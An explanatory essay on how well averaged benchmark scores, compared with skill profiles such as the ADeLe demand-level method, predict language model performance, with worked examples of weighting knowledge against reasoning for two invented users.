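A model's training compute helps estimate how good it might be overall, but not whether it will be better at knowledge or reasoning. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the best scores on the first component rise clearly with compute, while those on the second and third hardly change. In the same analysis, small models hold fewer of the top places on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which need a lot of knowledge, than on the hardest part of MATH.

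Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made the comparison with release date in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They divided 38 models from the second Open LLM Leaderboard into four groups by release date. They fitted a curve to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two groups to predict the third, and so on. When they predicted a benchmark, they calculated the first component from only the other five.

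| Basis of the prediction | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| First component of the other benchmarks | 6.8 |
| Rating from human preferences | 8.0 |
| Training compute | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

Predictions from the first component had less than half the error of predictions from release date, so a shared upward trend can't be the only reason that benchmark scores predict one another. When the weights are nearly equal, this component is close to a plain average of standardised scores, so the result is also good evidence for averages. But all six benchmarks came from one leaderboard with one tester, so predicting a score there should be easier than predicting whether a model can finish a day's work.

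### Human preferences and paid work

The human preference ratings came from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same request and choose the better one. Pimpale and colleagues found that these ratings predicted benchmark scores almost as well as the other benchmarks did. People therefore tend to prefer models that score well on benchmarks, at least across models of very different strengths.

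Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), however, argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that tests of "intelligence" are a poor guide to practical performance. They compare models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with their LMArena ratings, and people often prefer the model with the lower puzzle score. The puzzle scores also rank the models differently from three other tests: OpenBookQA, extracting names and other details from text, and answering programming questions.

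The finding weakens the case for relying on one type of puzzle, but it isn't direct evidence against an average of varied benchmarks. Dhar and colleagues give no correlation coefficient for these comparisons, so it's hard to tell how weak the link is. OpenBookQA is also an odd choice for a practical task, since it consists of multiple-choice questions on elementary science and is often included in averages itself.

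In Zhu's analysis of 96 model configurations, the closest evidence on paid work, three factors predicted scores on four work-like benchmarks only slightly better than a plain mean of the other tests did. But a simulated project has no client who can reject the result, and the configurations varied widely in strength. Both the factors and the mean may predict performance much less well when someone is comparing the best few models for an actual job.

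The software around a model can also matter as much as the choice of model. Pimpale and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified in a simple setup with three tools, and it fixed about 33% of the bugs. The best public system known to use the same model fixed 62.2%. Because both systems used the same model, neither its average score nor its profile could have predicted the 29-point difference.

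### Jobs that need two skills at once

Benchmarks mostly test one skill at a time, while many real requests need several. In *Law of the Weakest Link*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on both kinds of task, using 1,400 prompts that covered seven skills, such as reasoning, coding and tool use, and seven pairs of them. One example of a pair is a request to look up Tokyo's rainfall over the past ten years and explain the trend step by step. A model that reasons well but searches the web badly will have no reliable rainfall data to explain.

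In a test of 17 models on tasks that combine two skills, 38 of the 58 scores were lower than the model's scores on either skill alone. The other 20 fell between the two, but closer to the weaker one. The average of the two skills would therefore have been too high a prediction every time.

Part of the gap may arise because the paired prompts, which were mostly new, were harder than the others. A language model also did the marking, and its marks correlated at only about 0.7 with those of human experts. A follow-up experiment is more convincing because it changed the skills themselves. When Zhong and colleagues gave models extra instructions that improved the weaker skill, the paired score rose substantially. Changing the stronger skill usually made little difference.

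On a job that requires two skills, a model that scores 90 on one and 50 on the other will probably do worse than a model that scores 70 on both. Both models average 70, so a profile contains information that the average loses.

Dhar and colleagues point out that an average also doesn't show how a model's success depends on difficulty. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions are easy and half are hard. One model gets 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right, and another gets 50% of each right, so both average 50%. If 80% of a user's questions are easy, the first model will get 74% of them right and the second 50%.

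### How ADeLe describes tasks and models

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to combine skills and difficulty in one method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels). They rate each question on 18 scales. Eleven measure how much the question demands of general abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding text, and five measure how much it demands of areas of knowledge, such as natural science. The last two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it involves.

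Each demand has a level from 0 to 5 or above. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to primary school, middle school, high school, a first degree and postgraduate study. The levels are meant to be spaced so that about one person in 10 could answer a level-2 question, one in 100 a level-3 question, and so on. The researchers haven't calibrated this rule of thumb by testing people. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

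GPT-4o assigned levels to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks by following written descriptions with examples, making almost 290,000 judgements in total. On a sample of 50 questions for each scale, its levels agreed well with those that five people settled on after discussion. All five had co-written the study, so outsiders might interpret the descriptions differently.

To build a model's profile, Zhou and colleagues ran it on all the questions. For each scale, they kept only the questions that had no other demand at a higher level, and fitted a curve to the share of correct answers at each level. The model's ability on that scale is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right. Unlike factor scores or the Epoch Capabilities Index, these abilities don't depend on which other models took the test.

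The 2026 version of the study, published in *Nature*, shows how the two profiles fit together. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on a larger model's reasoning, has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. These are its scores on four benchmarks that are all supposed to test reasoning:

| Benchmark | Score | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
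| GSM8K | 90.5% | Low levels of reasoning, typically 1 or 2 |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Moderately high levels of mathematical reasoning |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much more scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Levels of reasoning around 4 and sometimes 5 |

The average is 56.2%, which is close to the scores on GPQA and OlymMATH Easy and far from the other two. Although the GPQA and OlymMATH Easy scores are similar, the model loses points on OlymMATH Easy because the reasoning is hard, and on GPQA largely because it lacks the knowledge. A user who needs help with science would want to know whether the model's errors come from weak reasoning or missing knowledge.

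The demand levels also show when a benchmark's name is misleading. Zhou and colleagues found that the questions in MedCalcBench, which is supposed to test medical calculation, vary mainly in how carefully a model has to scan the text for relevant details. Someone who weighted it heavily when choosing a model for medical arithmetic might be measuring the wrong thing. However, Zhou and colleagues' cut-offs for deciding what a benchmark measures are somewhat arbitrary, and a different cut-off would change some of these conclusions.

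### How well ADeLe predicts

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest, a program that combines the results of many simple decision trees, for each of 15 models. Each forest took a new question's 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, and estimated the probability that the model would answer correctly.

They compared it with two other programs. One was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict from the question whether the tested model would succeed. The other was a random forest given the question's average word embedding, a list of numbers representing the meanings of its words. The table gives each program's AUC, which measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is no better than chance).

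| New questions from | Demand levels | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings | Model's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The average score gets 0.50 because it gives every question the same probability of success, so it could not have done better on this test. Zhou and colleagues accept that an average can be somewhat useful for choosing between models, but here the task is to predict which questions one model will get right. The fine-tuned Llama model, a stronger baseline, predicted this as well as the demand levels did on familiar tasks but less well on new benchmarks. This suggests that the demand levels capture something more general than the wording of the questions.

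The probabilities predicted from the demand levels were also closer to the actual success rates on new benchmarks, differing by an average of 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned Llama model. This matters to a user who wants to estimate how many requests a model will handle correctly, rather than only identify the risky ones.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. In the study itself, 0.88 is the AUC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, not the percentage of correct predictions. The AUC falls to 0.83 on new benchmarks.

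Predictions were worse for reasoning models. On new benchmarks, the AUC was 0.71 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.68 for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, since the program has few failures to learn from when a model succeeds on nearly everything. That shortage will have become worse, because much more powerful models and agents have appeared since the ADeLe Team developed version 1.0, as the team acknowledges in a later essay.

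Six of the scales were enough to predict almost as well as the full set, so the method's success doesn't show that all 18 abilities are needed. The measures of how unusual, long or guessable a question is also contributed a good deal, and they don't measure knowledge or reasoning. The random forest isn't given a model's 18 ability levels. It learns directly from the questions the model got right and wrong, so the results don't show that the ability profile itself predicts performance. They support the demand levels more than the profile.

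An essay by the ADeLe Team argues that a single index such as Epoch AI's predicts less because it has only one dimension and its scale shifts as new models and benchmarks are added. The single dimension is a plausible reason, given the results on new benchmarks. The shifting scale makes scores from different dates hard to compare, but it needn't make the index worse at predicting at any one time. The essay doesn't test the two methods on the same tasks, and they are designed to predict different things. Ho and colleagues predicted a model's time horizon, while ADeLe predicts success on individual questions.

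### What a profile costs

Averaging scores copied from a public table takes almost no work. Using ADeLe requires running the model on 16,108 questions, which Zhou and colleagues say can take from a few GPU hours to thousands for a large model. A lighter version with 6,179 questions gives nearly the same profiles in a little over a third of the computing time.

For each new task, a language model has to judge every question on 18 scales, so a set of 1,000 questions needs 18,000 judgements. Preparing the questions and interpreting the results can take an expert from several hours to a few days. A small model needs less compute to make the judgements but is less reliable. Llama 3.1 8B agreed less closely with people than GPT-4o did, and predictions based on its judgements were moderately worse.

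Once the judgements and results exist, training the random forest for one model takes about 4 seconds on a laptop, compared with about 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama model.

### Weighting scores by intended use

Most users can get much of the benefit of a profile without ADeLe by weighting the subscores to match their needs. Suppose a library and a payroll office are choosing between two invented models, M and N. The library wants a model to answer visitors' factual questions, and nine-tenths of its requests need only recall. The payroll office wants one to work out wages and deductions, and four-fifths of its requests need reasoning.

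| | M | N |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge score | 80 | 62 |
| Reasoning score | 50 | 74 |
| Equal-weight average | 65.0 | 68.0 |
| Library: 90% knowledge, 10% reasoning | 77.0 | 63.2 |
| Payroll office: 20% knowledge, 80% reasoning | 56.0 | 71.6 |

Both would choose N if they went by the average. N is the better choice for the payroll office, but the library would get about 14 fewer correct answers per hundred questions than with M. If they used the weighted scores, each would choose the better model, provided that the subscores reflect how well the models handle the kind of requests it gets.

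If w is the share of requests that need knowledge, the models do equally well when:

80w + 50(1 − w) = 62w + 74(1 − w)

This gives w = 0.57, so M is better for anyone with more than 57% knowledge requests. The weights needn't be exact. If the library sorted 200 past requests and found that 180 needed only recall, its estimate of 90% would have a standard error of about 2 points, far too small to change the choice. A user close to 57% would find it harder to decide but would lose little by choosing the wrong model.

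Weighting matters most when models have similar overall strength. If N scored 85 on knowledge and 90 on reasoning, it would rank first under any positive weights, so it would be the better choice for both users. This may be why Zhu's three factors improved only a little on a plain mean across a wide range of models, even though a profile can matter a great deal to a user choosing between two similar models.

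The calculation assumes that each request needs either knowledge or reasoning. If every request needs both, and success on one is independent of success on the other, M will succeed on 40% of requests (0.80 × 0.50) and N on 46%. A user who gave knowledge a weight of 60% would choose M, by 68.0 to 66.8, and would get worse results. Predicting performance on such requests requires a test that combines the skills, or at least multiplying the scores instead of adding them.

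The subscores may also fail to predict performance on the user's own questions. A model with a high score on general trivia may know little about the history of one town, just as the large Llama model that led on SimpleQA did badly on questions about Korea. The library could check by running both models on 100 of its own questions. If the gap is 14 points, as expected, it will be a little over twice its standard error, enough for a reasonably confident choice. Detecting a 4-point gap as clearly would take about 1,000 questions, and with a gap that small, price or speed might matter more.

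When one user is comparing two models, this direct test is usually better than any prediction from public scores. Predictions are more useful when there are dozens of models, or when only an expensive expert can mark the answers. The library could use subscores to cut a long list to three or four models, then test only those on its own questions.
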